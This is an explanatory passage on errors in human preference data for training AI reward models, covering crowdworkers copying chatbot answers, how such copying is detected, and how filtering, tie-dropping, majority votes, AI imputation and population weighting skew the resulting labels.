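The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gordon and colleagues accepted only participants with high approval ratings, which would have excluded many bad accounts. Their software detects automated programs, so it should pass a person who answers in an ordinary browser but pastes the hard questions into a chatbot. That person might well fail a test that examines the answers. The 2.4% benchmark may also be too low for people working at home, who are probably more distracted than people tested under supervision.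 If 6% of ordinary people at home would fail, Prolific's result is consistent with there being no agents. Both studies found far higher rates on MTurk than on Prolific, so a developer can act on that ranking even though the rates themselves are uncertain.

### AI use in text-heavy work

Human raters who use AI are probably a bigger problem for preference data than AI agents are. Raters have to read long replies and often write explanations, and a chatbot can do both in seconds.

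In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts. Using a classifier trained on human and AI summaries, they estimated AI use at 33–35%. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% without restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Only 11 of the 31 workers identified as AI users by the most reliable signs admitted it.

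These data date from 2023, and later estimates vary widely with the method. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that their keystrokes could not have produced, despite measures to deter this. The check misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, so the true rate may be higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of AI, such as the remark "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", in up to 45% of submissions to one lab.

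*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Most of the 44 excluded the responses, but six kept them in the data without marking them. Nine of the researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

There is also direct evidence from work on commercial models, but no estimate of how common the problem is. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them knew of workers who had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it. Earlier, Futurism reported on leaked documents about Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. The documents describe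 contributors to a program supposed to be staffed by experts who submitted gibberish and GPT-generated reasoning, and were often paid for it.

None of these studies measured how often raters use AI just to choose between two replies. The temptation is greater when each reply runs to several pages than when the task is a single click on two short replies.

### Why copied preferences can do more harm than random clicks

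Suppose the developer's process is otherwise perfect, so the estimate would match the true 50%. If a fifth of the raters click at random, the estimate stays at 50%. If they instead copy a chatbot that picks the cautious reply 90% of the time, the estimate rises to 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). After training with a τ of 0.1, the assistant would then give the cautious reply about 96% of the time.

In the developer's actual data, coverage, nonresponse and random slips had already lowered the share to 41%. The same copying would raise it to 51%, and a comparison with the true share would show almost no error because the large errors would cancel each other out.

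Random clicking distorts lopsided preferences, but repeating questions reveals it. A rater who copies a chatbot, however, will usually give the same answer twice, because the chatbot usually does. If the reward model gives consistent raters more weight, it will count the copier's answers more than those of a tired but honest person. Written explanations don't expose copying either. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, the AI summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones.

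Copied answers also resemble one another. The AI summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, against 27.1% for the human summaries. If two hundred raters copy the same model, they provide little more information about people than one such rater would, but the dataset shows two hundred people who agree. This effect can occur even without complete copying. When Schroeder and colleagues added AI suggestions to a labeling task, the overall distribution of labels moved towards the model's.

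In the keystroke study, however, participants who outsourced their written answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than others but were less consistent on questionnaire scales. Some may have used AI for the written answers and rushed through the scales. If raters do the same with preference data, their choices will be close to random even though their explanations look excellent.

Copying from a chatbot matters less when a question has a right answer. A chatbot may give the maximum dose of a painkiller more accurately than the rater would, and developers openly use AI labels for many purposes. The harm arises when a developer pays for labels that reflect human taste and unknowingly receives labels made by a model.

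### Checks when no answer is correct

AI-written text is becoming harder to recognize by its fluency, and when a rater only clicks on an answer, there is no text to examine. The instructions that Cox obtained describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid the people who review OpenAI contractors' work from using them. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and must not tell workers what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also prevents honest workers from answering the accusation.

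The other common clue is unusually fast answers, cited by 28 of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who admitted using AI took about 22% less time, but the difference was no longer clear when workers had to spend time getting around obstacles to copying.

A golden question is one whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) chose golden questions for preference data by taking the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They then tested 90 Prolific members and found that passing these questions predicted accuracy on the other pairs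 better than passing traditional attention checks such as "Please select the first option", which raters can easily spot.

"Accuracy" in that test means agreement with existing labels, however, so the questions may partly select people with conventional tastes. Suppose a developer uses ten golden questions and requires eight matches. If the answers are independent, the pass rates are:

| Rater | Chance of matching each answer | Chance of passing |
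|---|---|---|
| Careful, with typical tastes | 90% | 93% |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | 70% | 38% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 5% |
| Copies a chatbot | 95% | 99% |

Most of the random clickers fail the check, but nearly all the copiers pass. Most of the careful raters with unusual tastes fail too. If they made up 20% of the pool before the check, they would make up 9% after it.

Suppose instead that the reward model that selected the questions was trained on ratings from people who liked thorough answers, so the raters who prefer blunt replies are the ones with a 70% chance of matching. The share of raters who prefer the cautious reply would rise from 41% to 63% without anyone changing their mind. A developer can limit this damage by using golden questions only for plain failures, such as a reply in the wrong language. Such questions would also identify the contractor who told Cox they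 sometimes chose the worst reply on purpose, which repeated questions might not reveal.

Hiring experts to check each rater doesn't solve the problem, because experts have tastes too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check 100–500 of a rater's labels to judge the rater's effort with reasonable confidence. They generously assumed that the expert knows how the population divides on every pair.

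They recommend repeated questions instead, which don't penalise unusual tastes. If a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest, the chance that two answers to the same pair agree is

Agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that even a careful judgment amounts to a guess on the second showing. With δ at 0.1, an agreement rate of 77% implies that the rater judged 60% of the pairs carefully. But the formula assumes that careless people flip coins. A rater who always clicks on the left will agree with herself every time unless the developer swaps the replies, and a copier will look perfectly careful.

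### Peer prediction with an AI baseline

Peer prediction scores a rater by how well her answers predict other raters' answers, so it can be used when the correct answers aren't known. Older versions fail when many raters copy the same AI, because the copiers' answers predict one another very well. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) remove from the score the agreement that an AI could have produced.

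Raters who respond to what is in front of them should agree more often on the same pair than on two different pairs. To measure this, the developer asks an AI to judge the pairs the raters judged and groups them by its answer. The developer then compares each rater with another chosen at random, calculating how often the two gave the same answer to the same pair and how often their answers matched on two different pairs from the same group. The rater's score is the first rate minus the second.

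In a hypothetical example, the AI picks the cautious reply on half of the pairs. Within that half, the symptom sounds worrying in half of the pairs and trivial in the rest. The cautious reply is preferred by 90% of careful raters when the symptom sounds worrying and by 30% when it sounds trivial. On the pairs where the AI picks the blunt reply, the pattern is reversed.

| Two raters | Agree on the same pair | Agree on different pairs | Score | Agree on different pairs with the same AI answer | Score with AI baseline |
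|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 70% | 50% | 20 | 52% | 18 |
| One careful, one copying the AI | 60% | 50% | 10 | 60% | 0 |
| Both copying the AI | 100% | 50% | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| One careful, one clicking at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Without the AI baseline, two copiers get the highest score of all. With it, they score no better than someone clicking at random.

The method assumes that raters are similar enough for one person's answers to help predict another's, and that the pairs are similar enough to compare. After sorting, careful people must still agree with one another more than copiers agree with them or with each other. The developer's AI must therefore behave much like the one the raters use. The method also assumes that a rater who cheats copies or guesses on some pairs, and doesn't blend her own view with the AI's.

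Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this method on 10,461 comparisons that Prolific members had made between AI answers, replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4. The method scored a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods. In a tenth of the simulated crowds, the older methods did so 45% of the time or less, so they ranked cheaters above real people more often than not. If cheaters copied a newer model that predicts human choices more closely, there would be less human agreement for the method to detect.

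Some real raters scored below the average cheater. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that these raters may also have been cheating or had difficult pairs, but unusual tastes could have the same effect. In the invented case, a rater who sincerely prefers the blunt reply every time scores 0, the same as a copier, because her answer never depends on the pair. Someone whose preferences are the opposite of everyone else's scores −18, below a person clicking at random.

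A developer could compare the choices of low-scoring raters with the AI's. The rater who always prefers bluntness matches the AI on only half of the pairs, while a rater who copies the AI matches it on nearly all. Repeating questions with the replies swapped would distinguish the rater who prefers bluntness from someone who clicks at random. An honest rater whose preferences happen to match the AI's would still look like a copier, so the developer would need better evidence before refusing to pay.

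### Paying for careful work

Many platforms pay a bonus to raters who pass a quality check. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, a rater chooses how hard to work, and the developer sees only the results of n checked items. A calculating rater will work just hard enough to clear a pass mark, whereas a bonus that rises steadily with the measured score always rewards extra effort. With the rising bonus, the developer's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√(n log n) for the pass mark, so fewer checks are needed.

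The model doesn't allow for a rater who can get a high score with no effort. If bonuses depend on golden questions or repeats, copying a chatbot may be the easiest way to earn them. It is still unclear whether higher base pay would make copying less common. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered experiment with about 4,000 planned participants, is designed to test this. A bonus based on peer prediction with an AI baseline would pay nothing for copying, but also nothing to a careful rater who prefers the blunt reply every time.

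## Errors introduced when answers are processed

Developers usually process raters' answers before training on them. They remove suspicious raters, discard ties and disputed pairs, convert scores into choices, merge several people's answers into one label, and sometimes have an AI label what remains. Errors introduced by these steps are called processing errors. They can occur even if every rater was honest and attentive, so hiring better raters doesn't remove them.

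Survey organisations edit their data too. Good practice is to write down each editing rule before looking at the results, count the cases it changes, and check how much the results depend on it. Keeping the raw answers lets other people undo the editing. At this point in the running example, 41% of the raw labels favour the cautious reply, compared with a true share of 50%.

### Removing raters and disputed pairs

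Removing careless raters also removes their real preferences, and the choice of removal rule can change the results. In PluriHarms, filtering by consistency reportedly flipped 18.6% of the harm verdicts. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had people rate replies on five scales. They removed anyone who failed attention checks, took less than five minutes over a 15-minute task, or gave the same answer on every scale. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, these rules removed about a quarter of the recruits. Besides reporting the rules and the number removed, a survey researcher would compare the ratings of the people removed with those of the people who stayed, because someone who answered "neutral" five times may have been bored or may have been giving a real opinion of a dull reply.

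NVIDIA's teams also remove individual answers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected ratings from up to five people per item and kept the three that agreed most. This and other checks removed about half of all the ratings. Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to preferences, then dropped any pair on which the three closest answers were more than two points apart. They reasoned that such pairs were too subjective or that raters had missed something important.

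Suppose five raters use a scale from −3 (the blunt reply is much better) to 3 (the cautious reply is much better), and answer 2, 1, 1, −2 and −3. The group is about evenly divided, with an average of −0.2. A rule that keeps only the three closest answers leaves 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.3 and round to 1. The file then shows a preference for caution and no dissent. Any measure of agreement calculated after this step will be high because the rule kept only answers that were close together.

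Disputed pairs are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people. On about 39% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which reply was better, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In the running example, if a developer had three raters judge each pair and kept only the pairs on which they all agreed, 73% of the pairs would be discarded and the share favouring caution would fall from 41% to 25%.

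In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) filtered a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for judging replies, then labeled each pair under a given criterion. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then 15% because the labels conflicted. The total discarded is 38% if both percentages refer to the original set, or 35% if the second refers to what was left after the first cut. The team removed roughly 2,000 items and kept 3,725.

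Removing items on which annotators disagree is easier to defend when they judge by a stated criterion. If two people disagree about which reply is shorter, for example, at least one of them is wrong. But many criteria leave room for taste, and three doctoral students in one field may agree on things that other people would dispute. A reward model's score on the remaining items also doesn't measure how it handles the disputed ones.

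### Dropping ties

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so developers often discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta's rule for Llama 3, which was to keep pairs in which one reply was rated "better" or "significantly better" than the other and discard pairs of similar replies.

Take the earlier case of 100 raters, of whom 30 prefer the cautious reply, 20 prefer the blunt one and 50 have no preference. The reward gap depends on what the developer does with the 50:

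| Treatment of ties | Reward gap | Cautious replies after training (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.41 | 98% |
| Count each as half a vote for both replies | 0.20 | 88% |
| Rao–Kupper model | 0.27 | 94% |
| Davidson model | 0.41 | 98% |

The last two rows use extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that people notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold α:

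P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B − α)

Exchanging A and B in the same formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson's 1970 version keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as it would be without ties. Dropping ties gives the right gap for a single pair under Davidson's assumption, but exaggerates it under Rao and Kupper's. Both models need a count of the ties, which a developer doesn't have if the ties were deleted or the form never offered them as an option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that when the form offers no tie option, the learned gaps can badly misstate how strong people's preferences are.

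Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping ties when training translation and summarisation models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs. Adding near-tied pairs as if one reply had clearly won made the models worse, which is a practical reason for the usual rule of discarding ties. When the researchers marked those pairs as ties and used either extension, performance didn't drop. However, they had identified the ties with automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people are indifferent.

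### Turning scores into pairs

A developer can convert scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one, but a small difference in scores then counts as much as a large one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the harm this can do. A chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students badly.

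Suppose 80% of users score an answer that omits the grant 7 out of 10 and one that mentions it 6, while the other 20% score them 2 and 9. If each user chose the answer they scored higher, the answer that omits the grant would win by 80 to 20. But the answer that mentions it has the higher average score, 6.6 against 6.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to scores by least squares recovers these averages, whereas a model fitted to choices may not.

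Averaging scores assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's. Converting scores to choices isn't neutral either, since pairs with equal scores have to be dropped or settled arbitrarily. A developer should therefore keep the scores alongside the choices and count the tied pairs.

### Taking a majority

Many prominent projects take a majority vote before training and treat the minority's answers as noise, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If a share p of the labels favours caution and three independent raters judge each pair, the share of pairs labeled "cautious" after the vote is

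Majority share = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 41%, this is 37%. More raters push it lower:

| Raters per pair | Pairs labeled "cautious" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 11 | 27% |
| 101 | 3% |

As the number of raters grows, the figure approaches zero, because a majority prefers the blunt reply on every pair. If the majority's preference varied between pairs, the figure would approach the fraction of pairs on which most people prefer the cautious reply. After training with a τ of 0.1, a majority vote of three raters would by itself cut the assistant's use of the cautious reply from about 3% to 0.4%.

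Majority voting would change nothing on average at 50%, but here it magnifies a lean that earlier errors created. It also counteracts random slips, which had raised the share from 35% to 41%. A vote of three lowers the share to 37%, which a developer could call a correction if they believed that all the disagreement came from slips. A vote of five lowers it to 33%, below the 35% from before the slips. Training doesn't require a vote, since the Bradley–Terry loss can use every individual label.

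### One reward model for people who disagree

Fitting one reward model to everybody's labels combines their preferences by a particular rule, even if no vote is taken. Halpern et al. and Siththaranjan et al. both prove that the model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a reply to a randomly chosen alternative. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score, so real models follow the rule only roughly.

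When the loss is at its minimum, the model's average predicted win rate for each reply equals the reply's actual average win rate. A reply with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking replies by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

Add a middle reply to the running example, one that names the likely cause and lists the signs that would justify seeing a doctor. Suppose 55% of users rank the blunt reply first, the middle one second and the cautious one last. The other 45% rank the middle reply first, the cautious one second and the blunt one last. If raters compare every pair of replies equally often:

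| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to middle | Preferred to cautious | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Middle | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Cautious | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The middle reply gets the highest reward, although most users prefer the blunt one. The best-fitting gap between their rewards is about 0.53, so the model predicts that 63% of users prefer the middle reply to the blunt one, but 45% do. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, the blunt reply wins both of its contests and ranks first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another established voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of contests they win.

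Choosing the middle reply is easy to defend because nobody ranks it last, but Borda's method has long been criticised for favouring bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Voting rules have long been known to give different results, and Conitzer and colleagues give 23 rankings of three options for which three well-known rules each produce a different winner. A developer who adds or removes a majority vote is therefore choosing between voting rules, perhaps without knowing it.

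The Borda count also depends on which replies the developer includes in the comparison. The middle reply leads because it always beats the cautious one. If the cautious reply made up less than a tenth of the candidates, the blunt reply would come first even if no user changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues think this is a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer.

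### An experiment on processing choices

Ali and colleagues tested several of these steps on the same data. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five replies to prompts about gender. Each person gave every reply five ratings, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed by at least one point on 85% of the replies.

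The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in different ways, trained seven small models on each version with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change compared with no training:

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, collapsed to three points | −0.225 |
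| All ratings, collapsed to two points, without "neutral" | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the benefit may come from using all the ratings, whether or not the model learns that people disagreed. This simpler explanation fits the table at least as well. With about three raters and five possible answers, many replies have no majority answer, and the team broke ties at random. A "majority" label must often have been one person's opinion, which would explain why majority voting did little better than picking a rater at random.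 Averaging also leaves one label per reply, but it uses every rating and did almost as well as keeping them all. Requiring consensus left only about 260 replies, so its poor result may largely reflect a shortage of data.

The scale comparison tests the effect of converting answers after they were collected. All participants answered on a five-point scale, so the result can't show how people would answer if they saw only two options.

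The training method affected scores more than the choice of whose ratings to train on. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. In training for both qualities at once, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimization, which rewards replies that beat others from the same batch, cut toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029.

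GPT-4o-mini supplied all of these scores. Two experts checked 50 replies, and agreement with the automated scores averaged 85%. The outcome therefore shows which ratings lead to replies that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Conservative and Black participants gave the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness, so a model trained on their ratings might produce replies that they would rate higher but GPT-4o-mini would rate lower. Nobody asked the participants to judge the finished models, so the experiment can't show which version represents them best.

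One of the paper's headline figures, "18% less toxic", refers to odds. If half of women called a reply toxic, about 45% of men would.

### AI labels as imputation

When respondents leave a question blank, survey researchers often impute an answer, which means they fill in an estimate. One common method is to copy the answer of a similar person, such as someone of the same age and occupation. Developers also impute answers when they use an AI to label pairs that no person has judged, and they usually impute far more of them.

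For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people labeled a "gold" set, and several language models labeled a larger "silver" set after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which involved no people, reward models from the first stage checked the existing labels on tens of millions of pairs, and language models judged the pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the label.

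| What sound imputation requires | What Skywork-Reward-V2 did |
|---|---|
| Real answers to similar questions | Showed the AI judges similar pairs with human labels |
| Gaps that resemble the answered cases | Drew second-stage pairs from datasets that people had not labeled, so the resemblance is an assumption |
| Filled-in answers that vary as real ones do | Combined repeated AI judgments into one verdict |
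| An allowance for added uncertainty | Trained on AI labels as if they were observed choices |
| A mark on every filled-in answer | Kept gold and silver labels in separate sets |

Imputed answers should vary as real answers do, which matters most when people are divided. If 41% of people prefer a cautious reply to a blunt one, careful imputation fills in "cautious" for a random 41% of the missing answers. An AI that always gives the most likely answer never fills in "cautious". Keeping only the labels that match a reward model's preference similarly removes the "cautious" answers, because a model that has learned the 41% figure will score the blunt reply higher every time.

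Filled-in answers also make estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose people judge 200 pairs and an AI judges 800 more, using only what it learned from the 200. The usual formula for 1,000 labels gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the 200 real answers justify only 3.5. Survey researchers handle this with multiple imputation. They fill the gaps m separate times, with random variation, and calculate

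Total variance = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average sampling variance within the completed datasets and B is the variance between their estimates. If the AI is unsure, the filled-in versions differ and B grows. Reward model training has no standard equivalent.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed the labels on some discarded pairs and added them to an experimental model's training data. The model's average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a label makes sense if one reply is correct and the label is wrong, but on a matter of taste it replaces one person's preference with its opposite. Most of these labels probably came from AI, which limits that worry, but the team did not check the reversed pairs and warns that some may be wrong.

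The same paper gives good evidence against relying on AI labels alone. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models without human examples raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The human work was closer to fact-checking than to an opinion poll, because people followed written guidance for each pair and could use search engines and AI assistants. In a separate comparison, the full procedure added 3.2 points, while annotation by people who saw only the conversation and the two replies added 0.4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such guidance may leave out minority preferences.

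### When disagreement is plain error

Some disagreement between raters is error and should be removed. For example, if two replies add up a bill and only one gets it right, a rater who picks the wrong total as more accurate has made a mistake. If each rater independently errs 20% of the time, a majority vote of three raters errs only about 10% of the time. A reward model trained on the raw labels would instead learn that a fifth of people prefer the wrong total.

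Skywork-Reward-V2 also shows that cleaning data can help on a large scale. Adding filtered pairs improved on the team's starting model, while adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not. The gains extended to questions without right answers. On about 16,000 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, the team's new eight-billion-parameter model picked the answer the visitor preferred 77% of the time, compared with 62% for its predecessor.

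Accuracy of this kind depends only on which reply gets the higher score. In the running example, a reward model trained on a 41% share and one trained on a 0% share would both predict the blunt reply every time, so they would have the same accuracy. A developer therefore can't tell from such a benchmark whether a filter removed mistaken answers or a minority's preferences.

The developer could estimate what share of the discarded answers were mistakes by taking a random sample of them and asking the raters who gave them to choose again. Each rater would see the relevant fact, such as the correct total, but not how others voted. Those who change their answer had probably made a mistake, and those who don't may hold a different view. With 300 such answers, the estimated share of mistakes would have a standard error of at most three percentage points.

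## Weighting raters to match a population

Suppose half of the assistant's adult users are over 50, but only 20% of the developer's raters are. The younger raters choose the cautious reply 38% of the time and the older raters 53%, so the raw labels show 41%. If the developer weights the two age groups equally, the estimate rises to 45.5%. The true share is 50%, so the correction removes half of the error. After training with a τ of 0.1, the assistant would give the cautious reply about 14% of the time, compared with 3% without the weighting.

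Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the target population. Pollsters weight almost every survey and have several ways of doing it.

### Four methods and what each needs

Post-stratification sorts raters into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

Weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Here each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older rater gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The developer needs to know each rater's group and each group's share of the population. To weight by several traits, the developer needs the population share of every combination, such as women over 50 with a degree.

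Raking needs only the separate population totals for each trait. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, give the example of a population that is 48% male and 52% female, with 40% educated to high school level or less, 31% with some college and 29% with a degree. The software first adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on sex, then does the same for education. Adjusting for education may change the balance of the sexes, so the software repeats both steps until all the totals match.

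Propensity weighting estimates how likely people with given traits are to end up among the raters. The developer combines the raters' records with a reference file that represents the population, then fits a model that predicts which file each person came from. A rater's weight is the estimated probability of coming from the reference file divided by the probability of coming from the rater pool. This method can use many traits at once, but it needs a reference file that records all of them for each person. Mercer and colleagues had no such file, so they built one from a large census survey and imputed the missing traits, such as party identification, from other surveys.

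Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) predicts answers instead of weighting people. A statistical model first estimates the share preferring caution in every combination of traits. If a combination contains only three raters and all of them chose the blunt reply, the model doesn't conclude that nobody like them prefers caution. It pulls the estimate towards those for similar people. The second step averages the estimates by population size:

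Estimate = Σ (N_j × p_j) / Σ N_j

where N_j is the number of people in combination j and p_j is the estimated share. According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), MRP can handle more traits and interactions than standard weighting, but the choice of traits matters more than the choice of model. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that nobody has shown MRP to be "doubly robust", meaning that it would still work if either the model of people's answers or the model of who takes part were wrong.

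MRP also needs a population count for every combination of traits, which a developer may not have. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, shows how to calculate the full range of estimates consistent with the totals for each trait alone. Suppose the developer knows that half of its users are over 50 and half use the assistant daily, but not how many do both. The model estimates that caution appeals to 55% of older daily users, 60% of older occasional users, 30% of younger daily users and 45% of younger occasional users. The estimate for all users must then lie between 45% and 50%, depending on how many of the older users are daily users. In two well-known polling examples, Marbach found such ranges narrow enough to be useful.

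### The assumption they share

All four methods assume that, within the groups they use, people who took part resemble people who did not. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, write it as

P(R | Y, c) = P(R | c)

where R is whether someone responded, Y is what they think and c is their group. Once the group is known, a person's opinion must tell us nothing more about whether they responded. In terms of the nonresponse formula, the covariance between taking part and preferring caution has to be zero within each group.

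In the running example, suppose 44% of all younger users and 56% of all older users prefer the cautious reply, compared with 38% and 53% in the labels. Weighting the age groups to match the population doesn't close these gaps, which come from random slips and from differences between raters and users of the same age. The gaps account for the remaining 4.5 points of error.

Morandi and Viswanathan show how badly the assumption can fail for feedback buttons. They simulated thumbs ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of real satisfaction, and made dissatisfied users more likely to respond. The plain average of the ratings missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. Models that grouped the replies by topic, but had no outside information about response rates, still missed by 22 to 33 points, because unhappy users were more likely to respond within each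 topic too.

Many different satisfaction rates can produce the same ratings. Suppose 1,000 replies on one topic receive 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. A third of users may have been satisfied, with everyone equally likely to respond, or 80% may have been satisfied, with dissatisfied users eight times as likely to respond. When Morandi and Viswanathan supplied rough prior information about the two groups' response rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. They say any operator can get this information from its feedback channel, but an operator can't distinguish the two cases from the counts alone.

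### PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied post-stratification to training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from groups that are underrepresented among the raters.

The test used the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on screen layouts, which had 15 labels each for offensive language and for hate speech. The researchers kept 12 labels per tweet and calculated the share that said "offensive". They then invented a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A is less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, by a fixed number of percentage points, and type B is more likely by the same number. They varied this gap from 5 to 30 points and drew simulated labels for four training sets:

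| Training set | Labels per tweet | From type A | From type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, fewer labels | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same number of labels | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 12 | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

PAIR starts from the set with nine labels per tweet. Type A makes up 2/3 of the raters and type B 1/3, but each type is half of the population. The weights are therefore 0.5/(2/3), or 0.75, for type A and 0.5/(1/3), or 1.5, for type B. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so PAIR multiplies both by 4/3 to get whole numbers, 1 and 2. It then includes each type A label once and each type B label twice.

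The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on each set. They measured calibration error as the average distance between the model's predicted probability and the share of raters who called a tweet offensive. This error was larger with the unbalanced sets and grew with the gap between the types. With the adjusted set, it stayed close to its level with the representative set. The F1 score, which measures only whether the model's labels are correct, hardly differed between the sets.

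Suppose a population is split evenly between two types of people, and a tweet offends 50% of type A and 90% of type B, or 70% overall. In a pool of nine type A raters and three type B raters, the expected share is 60%. The majority label is still "offensive", so F1 doesn't change. But a reward model trained on comparisons between two responses, with preferences split 60/40 instead of 70/30, would learn a reward gap of 0.41 instead of 0.85 (the log-odds of each split).

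For hate speech, PAIR brought no clear improvement. Only 16.7% of the labels were "hate speech", and the models trained on the representative set had the worst calibration over part of the range. When Eckman and colleagues repeated the training on difficult tweets, where between 40% and 60% of raters had applied the label, the adjusted and representative sets gave similar results for hate speech, and both did better than the unbalanced sets. These tests were small, with 360 tweets for hate speech and 267 for offensive language.

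The larger limitation is that both types of rater were simulated. Type was the only systematic difference between raters, the researchers knew everyone's type, and a type B person in the pool behaved exactly like one outside it, so the assumption behind weighting was true by construction. The experiment shows that correct weights still help after training, which wasn't obvious in advance, but it can't show that weighting by age or education would work as well as weighting by type did.

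### The cost in variance

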